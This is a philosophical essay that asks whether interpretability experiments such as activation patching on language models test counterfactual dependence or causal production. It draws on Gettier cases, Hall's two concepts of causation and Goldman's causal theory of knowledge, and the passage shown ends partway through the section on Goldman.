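# Difference-making and production: which kind of causation tests of model knowledge reveal

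## Lucky true answers and what a causal condition is meant to add

One of the oldest problems in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, is how knowing something differs from merely being right about it. A person who guesses correctly is right but did not know. The same problem arises in research on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given "The capital of Australia is", a model will usually produce "Canberra". Researchers want to know whether the answer came from something the model had learned about Australia or from some accident of the wording. To find out, they change numbers inside the model while it runs and see whether the answer changes.

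These experiments test for causation, which comes in at least two kinds. One is dependence, in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The other is production, in which the cause brings about the effect through a connected series of intermediate events. Causal theories of knowledge require a connection between the fact and the belief, which sounds like production. But an experimenter who changes a number and sees whether the answer changes seems to be testing dependence. So it is not obvious that the experiments bear on knowledge in the way they appear to.

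### Justified true belief and the Barcelona case

Most modern discussion starts from an analysis with three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out. A person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. The usual name for this is "justified true belief". (Philosophers often call it the traditional analysis, though the encyclopedia entry points out that its attackers did most of the work of stating it.)

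The third condition, justification, is meant to rule out beliefs that are true by luck. Suppose someone flips a coin, feels sure for no reason that it will land tails, and it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005) gives the example of Hal, a hypochondriac who can't help believing he has a fatal illness and happens to have one. Both beliefs are true, but neither is knowledge. However, a belief can be justified without the person doing anything to justify it. Most people know that five plus five equals ten, though they would struggle to defend that belief.

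Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) shows that justification, truth and belief are not enough for knowledge. In one example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, since Jones has always had one in the past and has just offered Smith a lift in one. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and accepts the proposition "Either Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona" because he sees that it follows from Jones's owning a Ford. In fact Jones owns no Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's belief is true. It is also justified, assuming that one can be justified in believing something false and that justification carries over to whatever one correctly deduces from it, but it is not knowledge.

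A justified true belief that is true by luck, and so seems not to be knowledge, is now called a Gettier case. Such cases are much older than Gettier. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described travellers who mistake a mirage for water and then find real water under a rock at the same spot. In the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell described someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock.

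An anti-luck condition is whatever must be added to true belief so that its being true is not an accident. Justification, one attempt at such a condition, rules out the coin and Hal cases but not Smith's. One early proposal added that the believer must not have inferred the belief from anything false. This rules out Smith's belief, which he inferred from the false claim that Jones owns a Ford. The proposal has more trouble with a man in a park who sees a perfect robot dog and believes that there is a dog in the field, when a real dog happens to be standing a few feet away, out of sight. He is right by luck, but he arguably formed his belief just by looking, without inferring it from anything.

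In *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, Alvin Goldman (1967) argued instead that Smith lacks knowledge because the fact that makes his belief true, Brown's being in Barcelona, has no causal connection with his believing it. The same explanation applies to the hidden dog. A causal condition is meant to rule out such coincidental matches by requiring a causal connection between the belief and the fact.

One could hold that knowledge requires only true belief. People sometimes use "know" this way, as when a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria and counts the right answers. Much research on language models has counted in the same way. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compared this practice with five definitions from philosophy and found that a common protocol credits a model with a fact if it fills in one blank correctly. That is fine for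 a quick tally, but it can't distinguish a model that has learned a fact from one that answered correctly by luck.

### What happens inside a language model

A language model splits its input text, the prompt, into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from them and adds the result to them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives a fuller account in plain terms.

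Attention layers move information between tokens, so the list for a later word can take in material from the lists for earlier words. This is how "bank" comes to mean the side of a river in a sentence about mud and fish. The other layers work on one token at a time and can add information the program acquired in training. When the list for a token represents the Golden Gate Bridge, such a layer may add something that stands for "in San Francisco". After the last layer, the program converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token and picks one of the likely ones as the answer, or the beginning of it.

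A model's weights are numbers set during training. They determine what each layer does and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers that the layers compute for each prompt. From here on, "internal state" means the activations in some part of the network while it processes one input. A model stores facts in its weights, and recalling a fact on a given occasion involves internal states. Researchers can read and overwrite any of these numbers, which nobody can do with a living brain. Patching means replacing an internal state in one run with a value taken from another run or set by the experimenter.

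Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) distinguishes inflationists, who attribute mental states to the models, from deflationists, who are sceptical. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that a single inferred degree of belief predicts much of what the most capable models do, but they left the philosophical question open. The argument about luck does not depend on settling that question, so "model belief" here means only the internal state that leads a model to give an answer as true.

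### One right answer, two possible sources

Suppose a model receives this prompt: "The conference was held in Canberra, Australia. The capital of Australia is". It answers "Canberra", which is correct.

The model may have recalled the capital, with the word "Australia" triggering a layer that added information about the country's capital and attention carrying that information to the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. Or it may have copied, with attention carrying the name of a city from the previous sentence to the end instead. Suppose the organisers chose Canberra because a hall there was cheap, and the fact that it is the capital played no part. Then a model that copied is right by luck, because the same copying would have produced "Sydney" if the cheap hall had been in Sydney.

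The example is constructed, but both routes exist in real models. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, made them compete by using prompts that stated a false capital ("The capital of Poland is London") and then asked for the country's capital. They produced 62,992 such prompts by pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals. They then looked for attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, that pushed the model towards one answer or the other. In Pythia-1.4b, they found a head that favoured the memorized city. When they multiplied its contribution by a negative number, the model gave the city from the prompt 88% of the time and the memorized one 4% of the time.

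In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the behavioural part of this work on 31 models. All but the smallest could name at least 85% of capitals when nothing in the prompt interfered. When the prompt contained a false statement, the 31 models gave the memorized capital only about 30% of the time on average. So a model can have memorized a fact and still answer from the prompt. Whether it does so also depends on other details of the prompt. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93%. In Qwen3-14B, rephrasing the question shifted the rate of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. The roles of the heads are also less fixed than the Pythia result suggests. Fouilhé and colleagues cite later work in which heads swapped roles after a slight change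 in the conflict.

The Canberra prompt differs from all of these in two ways. Its first sentence makes no claim about capitals, so the tendency to copy from it is probably weaker. More importantly, memory and copying would both produce "Canberra", so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model relied on. The answer does show this in the Polish case, where the two sources lead to different words, "Warsaw" and "London".

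A model can also answer correctly without either copying or recalling the answer. It may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored that fact about the author, or because the name looks Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) re-examined 1,209 prompts that earlier researchers had used to study recall, all of which the model under study had completed correctly. They judged that 510 of the answers probably rested on shortcuts of this kind, and that 365 concerned facts so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorized them. Much of the evidence about how models recall facts may therefore come from answers that were not recalled.

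Is the copied "Canberra" a Gettier case? Strictly, only if something justifies it. If justification is just a matter of using a generally reliable method, then copying a nearby name might earn some, since texts do tend to repeat the names that matter in them. If that seems too generous, the case is closer to the coin toss. The luck is the same on either reading, and a ban on false premises would do nothing about it, because the conference really did take place in Canberra. (*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success (2026)* also compares models with Gettier's subjects, but for a different fault: the model does the right thing and then gives a wrong explanation of it. In the Canberra example no explanation is at issue, only the tie between the fact and the answer.)

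### From the fact to the answer in four links

If the model did recall the capital, a chain runs from Australia to its answer.

1. **Fact to training text.** Canberra is the capital, and because it is, people write that it is. Some of what they write ends up in the training data.
2. **Text to weights.** Training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts such texts better.
3. **Weights and prompt to internal state.** When the prompt arrives, the weights turn it into activations, some of which represent Canberra as the capital.
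4. **Internal state to answer.** Those activations make "Canberra" the most probable next word.

A model that copies also uses the last two links, but they carry the name of the conference venue. Its weights came from training too, but they contribute a tendency to repeat names, which would be the same if Melbourne were Australia's capital.

The second link is looser than it looks. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes an attempt to find the passages that most influenced a model's factual answers, among more than 160 billion tokens of training text. Many of these passages stated the fact, but others only strengthened the model's general expectations, such as which names are common or what sort of answer suits a type of question. An ordinary text search was better than the influence method at finding passages that contained the fact. The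 gap narrowed as models grew and trained on more text, but even a recalled answer may depend partly on passages that never mention its subject.

An experimenter can intervene at will only towards the end of the chain, by rewriting the prompt or patching the internal state, and can see the new answer at once. Intervening on the earlier links takes more work. For *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), researchers made up facts, wrote them into new training examples and trained a model until it had memorized them, so that they could be fairly sure which texts had taught it what. This experiment tested the second link, from text to model, but required further training. It also shows that the second link can work without a fact at the start of the chain, since the model learned claims that the researchers had invented.

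Researchers cannot intervene on the first link. They cannot move the capital of Australia to see how a model responds, and moving it now would not affect a model that has finished training. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) makes the general point that once training is over, a new change in the world cannot affect the output of a model that works only from its training text. For example, Fouilhé and colleagues note that what models had memorized about the men's football world champions went out of date in 2026, when Spain beat Argentina, the champions since 2022, in the final. A search tool or a sensor can let such a change affect a model's output, but through a different causal chain.

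### What a successful test might show

Now suppose a researcher patches the Canberra run by replacing the internal state at some point in the network with the one from a run about France, and the answer changes to "Paris". By the usual standard this is a success, because she has found a state that matters to the answer, but it leaves three questions open.

Her result does not by itself show that the fact makes a difference to the answer, because she changed an internal state but not the fact, which lies three links further back in the causal chain.

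The patched run shows what the network does with a state from elsewhere. To show that the fact produced the answer, we also need to know which process was at work in the original run, where the model could have recalled the stored capital or copied the city from the previous sentence.

A causal condition might rule out luck by requiring either dependence or production. If a belief avoids being lucky by depending on the fact, patching is at least the right type of test, and the difficulty is extending it back to the beginning of the causal chain. If the fact must instead produce the belief, a researcher could run every patching test perfectly and still measure the wrong thing.

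## Two notions of causation: making a difference and producing

A patching test could measure the wrong thing only if dependence and production sometimes occur separately. In everyday life they rarely do. When someone strikes a match and it lights, the striking produces the flame, and without the striking there would have been no flame. Philosophers therefore test theories of causation on contrived stories in which only one of the two relations holds. Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) uses such stories to argue that "cause" stands for two different relations, and much of the later dispute starts from this paper.

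### Dependence

Take two events, c and e. Then e depends on c if c and e are wholly distinct, both of them occurred, and e would not have occurred if c had not. The usual name for this is counterfactual dependence, because the last clause describes a situation contrary to fact. (Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, writes it as a pair of conditionals: if c occurred, e would occur, and if c did not occur, e would not. When both events did occur, the first conditional is true on the standard reading, so the second does the work.)

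"Wholly distinct" excludes connections that aren't causal. A football match would not have taken place without its first half, but the first half is part of the match and did not cause it. "Cause" here means one cause among many. A forest fire depends on the oxygen in the air and the dry timber as much as on the lightning, though most people would mention only the lightning.

The definition goes wrong if it allows reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause. Suppose a fall in air pressure makes a barometer drop and later brings a storm. If we reason that without the barometer's drop the pressure can't have fallen, and so there would have been no storm, the definition counts the drop as a cause of the storm. Requiring causes to come before their effects doesn't fix this, since the barometer did drop before the storm. Hall adopts a rule from Tim Maudlin for working out what would have happened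 without c. We keep the past as it was, change the world at the moment c occurred just enough to remove c, and let events unfold under the actual laws. In the example, the barometer then doesn't drop, but the pressure is still low, so the storm still comes.

Experimenters avoid the backwards inference more practically, by setting the cause themselves. If they hold the barometer's needle in place, they know why it hasn't dropped and can infer nothing from it about the air pressure. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward built theories of causation around this idea, which is called interventionism. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention that sets X from outside would change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X, so a doctor who gives a patient a pill and also orders a week's rest has not intervened on the pill alone. The intervention doesn't have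 to be possible in practice, so the moon's pull counts as a cause of the tides even though nobody can switch it off.

Beckers and Vennekens, in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, show how Pearl's version works with an example that Hall made popular. Two children, Suzy and Billy, like to throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock is enough to break it. One equation describes the set-up:

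*bottle shatters := Suzy throws or Billy throws*

The sign ":=" means that the right side determines the left, but not the reverse. To intervene on a variable, one deletes whatever normally determines it, gives it a fixed value (Pearl writes this as "do") and recalculates everything downstream. Suppose Suzy throws and Billy doesn't. Setting "Suzy throws" to false makes "bottle shatters" false as well, so the shattering depends on her throw. One can't reason backwards from the new value to the variable's causes, because the intervention has cut it off from them. Overwriting a number inside a language model during a run is an intervention in this sense, since the earlier layers no longer determine that number.

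### Rocks that arrive first, and rocks that arrive together

Now both children throw. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through where the bottle had been. Almost everyone judges that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not. But if Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. So the shattering does not depend on her throw, even though her throw caused it. This is a case of preemption, in which one cause brings about the effect and so stops a backup that would otherwise have done it.

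The philosopher David Lewis, who did most to develop the counterfactual theory, had a repair that works for some cases of preemption. He counted c as a cause of e if a chain of dependence leads from one to the other, even if e doesn't depend on c directly. Suppose Billy holds his rock ready but puts it down when he sees Suzy throw. Her rock's being in mid-air depends on her throw. The shattering in turn depends on the rock's being in mid-air, because by then Billy has given up, and if the rock vanished the bottle would survive. (The ban on backwards reasoning matters here too. Without it, one could argue that if the rock had not been in the air, Suzy can't have thrown, so Billy would have, and the second link of the chain would disappear.)

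The repair fails when both children have thrown. Billy's rock is already on its way, so the bottle would still break if any part of the flight of Suzy's rock were removed. Philosophers call this late preemption, because the effect itself stops the backup.

Suzy's throw did affect the details of the shattering, since without it the bottle would have broken slightly later and in a slightly different way. But a gust of wind that nudges her rock also affects those details, and few people would call the gust a cause of the shattering. Hall also reports a case that Stephen Yablo suggested to him, in which Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with sensors and an engine. If Suzy's rock had strayed from its actual path at any point, the Smart Rock would have swooped in and broken the bottle in exactly the same way at exactly the same time. The Smart Rock never intervenes, so Suzy's throw breaks the bottle,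 but it makes no difference even to the details.

Joseph Halpern and Pearl offer another repair, which holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. With that fixed, nothing would have hit the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, so the shattering depends on her throw after all. This is a weaker sense of difference-making than dependence as defined above. Beckers and Vennekens object that the repair ignores why Billy's rock didn't hit, which is that it came too late. In the unpublished draft *Productive Causation*, Abrams objects that what counts as a cause will then vary with the facts one chooses to hold fixed.

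Preemption is easy to confuse with overdetermination, in which two or more causes, each enough alone, operate at once. If the two rocks strike the bottle at the same instant, the shattering depends on neither throw individually, as in preemption. It does depend on there being at least one throw, since setting both variables to false leaves the bottle whole. But here both rocks act on the bottle, whereas in preemption only one does. Lewis, in *Causation As Influence* (2000), says that both candidates in such symmetrical cases have an equal claim to be causes. Jonathan Schaffer argues that each of them is one.

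In both preemption and overdetermination, Suzy throws, Billy throws and the bottle shatters, and the same equation relates these three variables. Intervening on them therefore can't distinguish the two cases. That requires a further fact about what happened between the throws and the shattering, such as whose rock reached the bottle and when. The Canberra prompt raises the same problem if memory and copying would each have been enough for the answer.

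### The hiker and the boulder

A boulder comes loose above a mountain path. A hiker sees it coming and ducks, the boulder passes overhead, and the hiker walks on unhurt.

The hiker's ducking depends on the boulder's coming loose, since the hiker would not have ducked otherwise. The hiker's survival depends on the ducking, since standing upright would have been fatal once the boulder was in the air. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder's coming loose, since the hiker would also have survived if it had stayed where it was. So dependence is not transitive, meaning that e can depend on d, and d on c, without e depending on c.

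This undermines Lewis's repair, because his definition makes the falling boulder a cause of the hiker's survival. In Hall's version, Billy runs to stop Suzy from throwing a rock at a window, but he trips over a tree root and arrives too late. He would have stopped her if he hadn't tripped, and he wouldn't have tripped if he hadn't set out to stop her. By the chain definition, his setting out to stop her is therefore a cause of the window breaking. Yablo (2000), in *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation*, concludes that no existing counterfactual theory gives either a necessary or a sufficient condition for causation, because such theories miss causes that have a backup and count anything that causes a cause as a cause of the effect.

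Likewise, even if each of the four links from the fact about Australia to the answer "Canberra" depended on the one before it, that alone would not show that the answer depends on the fact.

### Five theses about causes

Most people who hear about the rocks know at once that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, without thinking about what would have happened otherwise. Her throw sent a rock, the rock flew to the bottle, and the bottle broke when the rock hit it. This is production. Hall characterises it by three theses:

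- **Transitivity.** Whatever causes one of an event's causes is also a cause of the event itself.
- **Locality.** A series of intermediate causes, continuous in space and time, runs from each cause to its effect.
- **Intrinsicness.** Whether a process is causal is a matter of what the process itself is like, together with the laws of nature. What goes on around it is irrelevant.

"Process" is vague, so intrinsicness needs a more exact definition. Hall's starts with an effect and all its causes back to some earlier time. Any structure of events that matches this one, in a world with the same laws, contains the same causal relations. If Suzy's throw causes the bottle to shatter when she is alone in the yard, it also does when Billy is there, because the events from her hand to the bottle are the same.

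Against these he sets two further theses, which are just as natural:

- **Dependence.** If one event depends on another that is wholly distinct from it, then the second is a cause of the first.
- **Omissions.** The failure of something to happen can be a cause, and it can also be an effect.

People who use the word "cause" seem to want all of this at once. Kistler's *Metaphysics of Causation* (2025) begins with a list of ten features associated with causation in both common sense and science, including intrinsicness and the dependence of effects on causes.

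### Billy shoots down Enemy

In Hall's main example, Suzy is flying a bomber to its target and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. Billy spots an enemy plane, whose pilot Hall calls Enemy, and shoots it down. Suzy notices none of this and bombs the target as planned. If Billy had not fired, Enemy would have shot Suzy down and the bombing would not have happened.

Hall calls this double prevention. An event (Billy's shot) prevents something (Enemy's attack) that would have prevented the effect (the bombing). The bombing depends on the shot, so by the thesis of Dependence the shot is one of its causes. Some people find this reasonable, since Billy deserves part of the credit. Others find it odd, since nothing Billy did touched Suzy's plane. Hall asked around and found that opinions varied a lot, so instead of relying on first reactions, he shows that counting the shot as a cause conflicts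 with each of the three theses about production.

**Locality.** The two men may have fought hundreds of miles from Suzy, and nothing travelled from the fight to her plane. If the shot caused the bombing, it did so across a gap in space and time. Action at a distance would then be commonplace. Even the classical laws of colliding balls would permit it, because one collision can prevent a second that would have prevented a third. A common reply is to fill the gap with absences: Enemy doesn't approach, Enemy doesn't fire, and so on until the bombs fall. But if these absences have a location, it is where Enemy would have been. Suzy might have swerved if he had attacked, and he would then have caught her somewhere she never actually flew.

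**Intrinsicness.** In an extended version of the case, Enemy was waiting for orders by radio when Billy fired, and his base was about to tell him to shoot down the nearest suitable target, which was Suzy. A second version differs only in that the base was going to call him home. Billy's shot, Enemy's crash, Suzy's flight and the bombing are the same in both. But in the second version Enemy was no threat to Suzy, so the bombing doesn't depend on the shot. Whether the shot counts as a cause would therefore depend on what officers far away intended to say. One could rescue Intrinsicness by including the officers' intentions among the causes of the bombing, so that the second version is no longer a copy of the first. Hall thinks this is ridiculous, because all one can say of those intentions is that without them the bombing would not have depended on Billy's shot.

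**Transitivity.** Enemy's alarm clock went off that morning. If it hadn't, he would have overslept, and Billy would have had nobody to shoot at. So the shot depends on the alarm, and the bombing depends on the shot. If both dependences are causal and causation is transitive, then the alarm helped cause the bombing of Enemy's own side. This case has the same structure as the boulder case, because the alarm both put Suzy in danger and put Enemy where Billy could remove that danger.

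Absences lead to the same conflicts. The bombing depends on Enemy's absence from the sky around Suzy, but no continuous series of events connects that absence to the bombs. There are also far too many absences. Hall typing his paper depended on no meteorite hitting the house and on the President not walking in to interrupt him.

Hall concludes that all five theses are true, but of different relations. Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness hold of production, while Dependence and Omissions hold of dependence. Suzy's throw produces the shattering although the shattering does not depend on it, whereas the bombing depends on Billy's shot, which does not produce it. The distinction also resolves an older puzzle. Heavy rain in April prevents a forest fire in May, so the trees are still there for lightning to set alight in June. It sounds wrong to say that the rain caused the June fire, but equally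 wrong to say that the rain had nothing to do with it. The fire depends on the rain, but the rain did not help to produce it.

Dependence and Omissions each conflict with each of the other three theses, but it doesn't follow that the five fall neatly into two families. Hall admits this and offers the grouping as a working hypothesis. Hall also leaves unsolved some cases that fit neither relation. Suppose Suzy has a second escort, who would have shot Enemy down if Billy had not. The bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, and the shot still doesn't produce it, yet people still give Billy some of the credit. They stop doing so if a magic shield, rather than a second escort, would have protected her.

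### How Hall defines production

Unlike dependence, "brings about" still needs a definition. Hall offers one that he calls speculative, and he is less sure of it than of the distinction itself. It covers only worlds with deterministic laws, in which nothing acts backwards in time or across a gap in time. He first finds the producers of an event in a case without complications, then uses that case as a blueprint for complicated ones.

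A set of events that all occur at one moment is *sufficient* for a later event e if the laws guarantee that e will occur, given that these events and no others occur at that moment. It is *minimally sufficient* if no smaller set within it is sufficient. Absences are not events and can't belong to such a set, so they never produce anything. When Suzy throws alone, the only set at the moment of her throw that is minimally sufficient for the shattering consists of the throw (along with background conditions, such as the bottle's standing there). A moment later, it consists of the rock's flight.

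An event has a *pure causal history* back to some time if two conditions hold. First, at every moment in between, there is exactly one minimally sufficient set for the event. Second, tracing the members of a later set back to an earlier moment leads to every member of the set at that moment and to nothing else.

The second condition excludes some disguised double preventers. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a window, and her throw also sets off an alarm that would bring down a steel shutter. At the same instant, Billy jams the alarm. Suzy's throw alone would not have been sufficient to break the window, because the shutter would have come down. The only minimally sufficient set at that moment therefore contains both the throw and the jamming, which makes Billy look like a producer of the broken window. A moment later, the only minimally sufficient set contains just the flying rock, which traces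 back to Suzy's throw alone. Since the earlier set also includes the jamming, the two sets don't meet the second condition, and Billy doesn't count as a producer.

The last step, which handles complications, defines an event c as a *proximate cause* of e if both belong to some structure of events that intrinsically matches a pure causal history, either actual or merely possible under the same laws. Then c produces e if a chain of one or more steps of proximate causation leads from c to e, so production is transitive by definition.

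When both children throw rocks at the bottle, there are two minimally sufficient sets at the moment of the throws, one for each child, so the shattering has no pure history. But Suzy's throw, her rock's flight and the shattering match the history that the shattering would have had if she had thrown alone, so her throw is a producer. Billy's throw is not a producer, because his rock never hit the bottle and so nothing that happened matches the history in which it does. In the Enemy case, Suzy's flight is sufficient for the bombing without Billy's shot. Any matching history would have to include her flight, so it could not include the shot.

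The weak point is the term "match". Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's, so when he throws, her rock never follows exactly the path it would have taken without him. Hall therefore has to count near matches as well as perfect ones, and in this paper he doesn't say how near they must be.

Another difficulty is that whether one thing produces another may depend on the level of description. Hall draws many of his examples as diagrams of simple units that fire and can make other units fire or stop them from firing. In one diagram, a box fires only when it receives signals from both c and d, and its firing makes e fire, so both c and d seem to produce e. But the box contains smaller units, and among these d's signal only blocks something that would have stopped c's signal, which makes d a double preventer. Hall's answer is that claims about production are relative to a level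 of description, so d produces e when the description includes the box but not when it includes only the box's parts. An engineer can likewise describe a language model in terms of layers, attention heads or single numbers. If Hall is right, there may be no definite fact about whether an internal state produced the model's answer until someone specifies the level.

### Physical connections

Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe looked for production in physics. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, quotes Salmon's claim that causal processes are exactly the physical connections between causes and effects that David Hume had looked for. Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* (2004), states the theory in two propositions:

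1. A causal process is the world-line of an object that possesses a conserved quantity.
2. A causal interaction is an intersection of world-lines at which the objects exchange a conserved quantity.

A world-line is an object's path through space and time. A conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum, is a quantity whose total stays the same in a closed system. Suzy's rock carries momentum from her hand to the bottle and gives some of it to the glass. Billy's rock also carries momentum, but it gives none to the bottle, which is already broken when the rock arrives. Tracing the momentum is enough to tell the two throws apart, without considering what would have happened otherwise.

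Dowe's theory is harder to apply to a language model than Hall's. Hall defines production in terms of laws and sufficient sets, so his definition can apply to any system with definite rules, including a program. Dowe's theory relies on conserved quantities such as momentum and energy, which belong to the chips on which the program runs. The number that represents a city at some layer is not conserved, because the network can copy it, double it or erase it.

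Absences carry no momentum, so on Dowe's view they cause nothing. He calls prevention, omission and double prevention "quasi-causation", which he explains as essentially the mere possibility of real causation. For example, someone prevents a bombing by blowing up the terrorists' van. The explosion interacts with a process already under way, the plot, which would otherwise have caused the attack. That interaction is actual causation, but it connects the explosion only with the plot and not with the attack, which never took place.

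The problem is that many apparent cases of causation turn out to be quasi-causation. Dowe himself points out that holding someone's head under water kills her by keeping oxygen from her, so strictly speaking the killer does not cause her death. Guns are another well-known example. In many of them, pulling the trigger only moves a catch that was holding back a spring, so it removes something that was preventing the shot. Dowe accepts these results. He adds that people sensibly use one word for both causation and quasi-causation, because the two are often hard to tell apart and are equally useful for explaining things and getting them done. He thinks the difference matters only in metaphysics.

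Schaffer replied in a companion chapter whose title, *Causes Need Not be Physically Connected to their Effects*, reverses Dowe's. He argues that absences are real causes, and that negative causation does everything anyone could want causation to do. In a passage quoted by Abrams, he says the relation Dowe excludes "paddles, waddles, and quacks like causation", while the one Dowe keeps has none of the usual signs. That overstates it a little, because Suzy's throw has several of the usual signs even though the shattering doesn't depend on it. But the drowning case is hard for Dowe to answer. If his view implies that holding a person's head under water until she dies doesn't cause her death, then physical connection is a poor guide to what people mean by "cause".

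### One notion or two?

Abrams draws the opposite lesson and holds that causation is only production. He agrees with Hall that dependence is a different relation, but denies that it is a kind of causation. His main argument is that things can also depend on one another logically or morally, and that dependence is causal only when some production lies behind it. If Suzy fails to water a plant and it dies, the death depends on her failure, but only because a biochemical process killed the plant and water would have stopped it. Someone can understand that process without having heard of Suzy, whereas her failure explains nothing unless something was killing the plant. Abrams thinks that Hall needed a second kind of causation only because he confused causing with explaining. All explanations appeal to some sort of dependence, so we should expect causal explanations to do so too.

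His best example is a stabbing. Suzy turns off the lights as she leaves the office, not knowing that Billy is still inside. Charlie comes in and stabs Billy, who can't see him coming. Billy would have got away if the lights had been on. The wound depends on both Suzy's and Charlie's actions, but only Charlie wounded him. One can describe everything that happened between the knife and the wound without mentioning Suzy.

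Helen Beebee also denies that absences cause anything, though she notes that this view is deeply unpopular. One reason is that people often speak of absences as causes. Most would say that a gardener who doesn't water the plants has killed them. But the plants would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, and nobody blames her. Some philosophers infer that causation by omission depends on who had a duty to act. Abrams replies that duties determine who is responsible, and that neither the gardener nor the Queen caused anything.

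Hall had expected something like this. He grants that production seems to be the more central notion, but he thinks it goes too far to deny that dependence is a kind of causation, because dependence guides decisions and explanations in the way causes do. This part of the dispute is close to being about the word "causation", though Abrams denies that it is. Both sides accept that production and dependence are two relations and that either can hold without the other. A philosopher who wants to rule out lucky belief could require dependence even if Abrams were right that it isn't causation.

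In *One Concept of Causation with Paul Henne*, the abstract of a talk, Henne argues that experiments on how people judge causes point to a single, counterfactual concept. *Causal Pluralism in Philosophy* (2022) also questions the psychological evidence for two concepts, and traces the apparent split to differences in the methods psychologists have used. Both claims are about what people have in mind when they say "cause". Even if both are true, Suzy's throw and Billy's shot could still stand in different relations to their effects.

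Beckers and Vennekens try to combine the two relations in one definition of causation. They treat dependence as sufficient for causation but not necessary, and production as necessary but not sufficient. They build production from a simpler notion, contribution. A condition contributes directly to an outcome if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that guarantees the outcome, but would not guarantee it without that condition. It can also contribute indirectly, through a chain of direct contributions. To get production, they add the time of each event. This rules out Billy's rock, which reaches the spot only after the bottle has broken, because causes can't come after their effects.

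However, the compromise changes what "production" means. If everything an effect depends on is a cause, and every cause is a producer, then everything an effect depends on is a producer. Billy's shot would have produced the bombing from hundreds of miles away, so production in their sense can't require Locality. Their conditions can also be negative, such as Billy's *not* throwing, which Hall would never count as a producer. Their single definition of "cause" is workable and may be a good one, but anyone who thinks a belief needs a connected process behind it would still have to require that process separately.

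Kistler argues that causal models, the kind built from variables and equations, describe causation between types of event, while physical processes account for causation between particular events. On this view, the two approaches don't compete. A model of the bottle gives the general fact that either rock would break it, and the path of Suzy's rock shows which one broke it this time.

Hall chooses between the relations by asking what each is for. An electron now and an electron a second ago are the same electron only if the earlier stage helped to produce the later one, and a mere double prevention between them would not be enough. For decisions, difference-making matters instead. Suppose you care only that your team wins, and it will certainly win if you stay on the bench but will probably lose if you play. You should obviously stay on the bench, even though you might help to produce a victory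 only by playing. Explanation uses both relations. "What led up to the window's breaking?" is answered by naming producers, while "Why did it break, given that Billy ran to stop Suzy?" is answered by citing his fall. Hall also lists causal accounts of knowledge among philosophers' uses of causation, but he doesn't work one out, so he leaves open which relation should connect a fact with a belief.

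## Goldman's demand that the fact be connected to the belief

Goldman published his causal theory of knowledge almost forty years before Hall separated production from dependence, so he did not say which of the two he meant by a causal connection. We have to work it out from his examples.

On Goldman's theory, S knows that p if and only if the fact that p is causally connected, in an "appropriate" way, with S's believing it. S is any person and p is any empirical proposition, roughly one that we learn from experience. (For other truths, such as those of arithmetic, Goldman thought that justified true belief was enough.) Nearly everything depends on the word "appropriate", which he explains by listing perception, memory, certain causal chains that the believer has worked out by inference, and combinations of these. He leaves the list open, saying that we might decide to add extrasensory perception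 if scientists proved that some people have it.

### Seeing and remembering

When a woman sees a vase in front of her, the vase is a cause of her belief that it is there. Suppose a hologram of a different vase, which looks exactly like a real one, is placed between her and the vase. She still believes, correctly, that there is a vase in front of her, but she doesn't see that there is, because the real vase is not a cause of her belief. If a friend who can see the real vase from one side tells her about it, she can know that it is there by testimony, though not by sight.

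Similarly, someone remembers a fact only if believing it earlier is a cause of believing it now. A feeling of remembering is not enough. Goldman imagines a man who perceives something, forgets it, and later hears it from someone else. Experimenters then artificially give him the impression of remembering it. He has believed the same thing twice and seems to remember it, but he doesn't, because his first belief has no effect on his present one.

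Goldman points to ordinary cases of seeing and remembering, and counts whatever process occurs in them as appropriate. He leaves it to scientists to describe what happens in the eye or the brain.

### Lava and smoke

A good deal of knowledge also needs inference. Someone finds solidified lava around the countryside and concludes that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. With solid arrows for causes and dashed ones for inferences, the case looks like this:

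*eruption → lava → belief in the lava ⇢ belief in the eruption*

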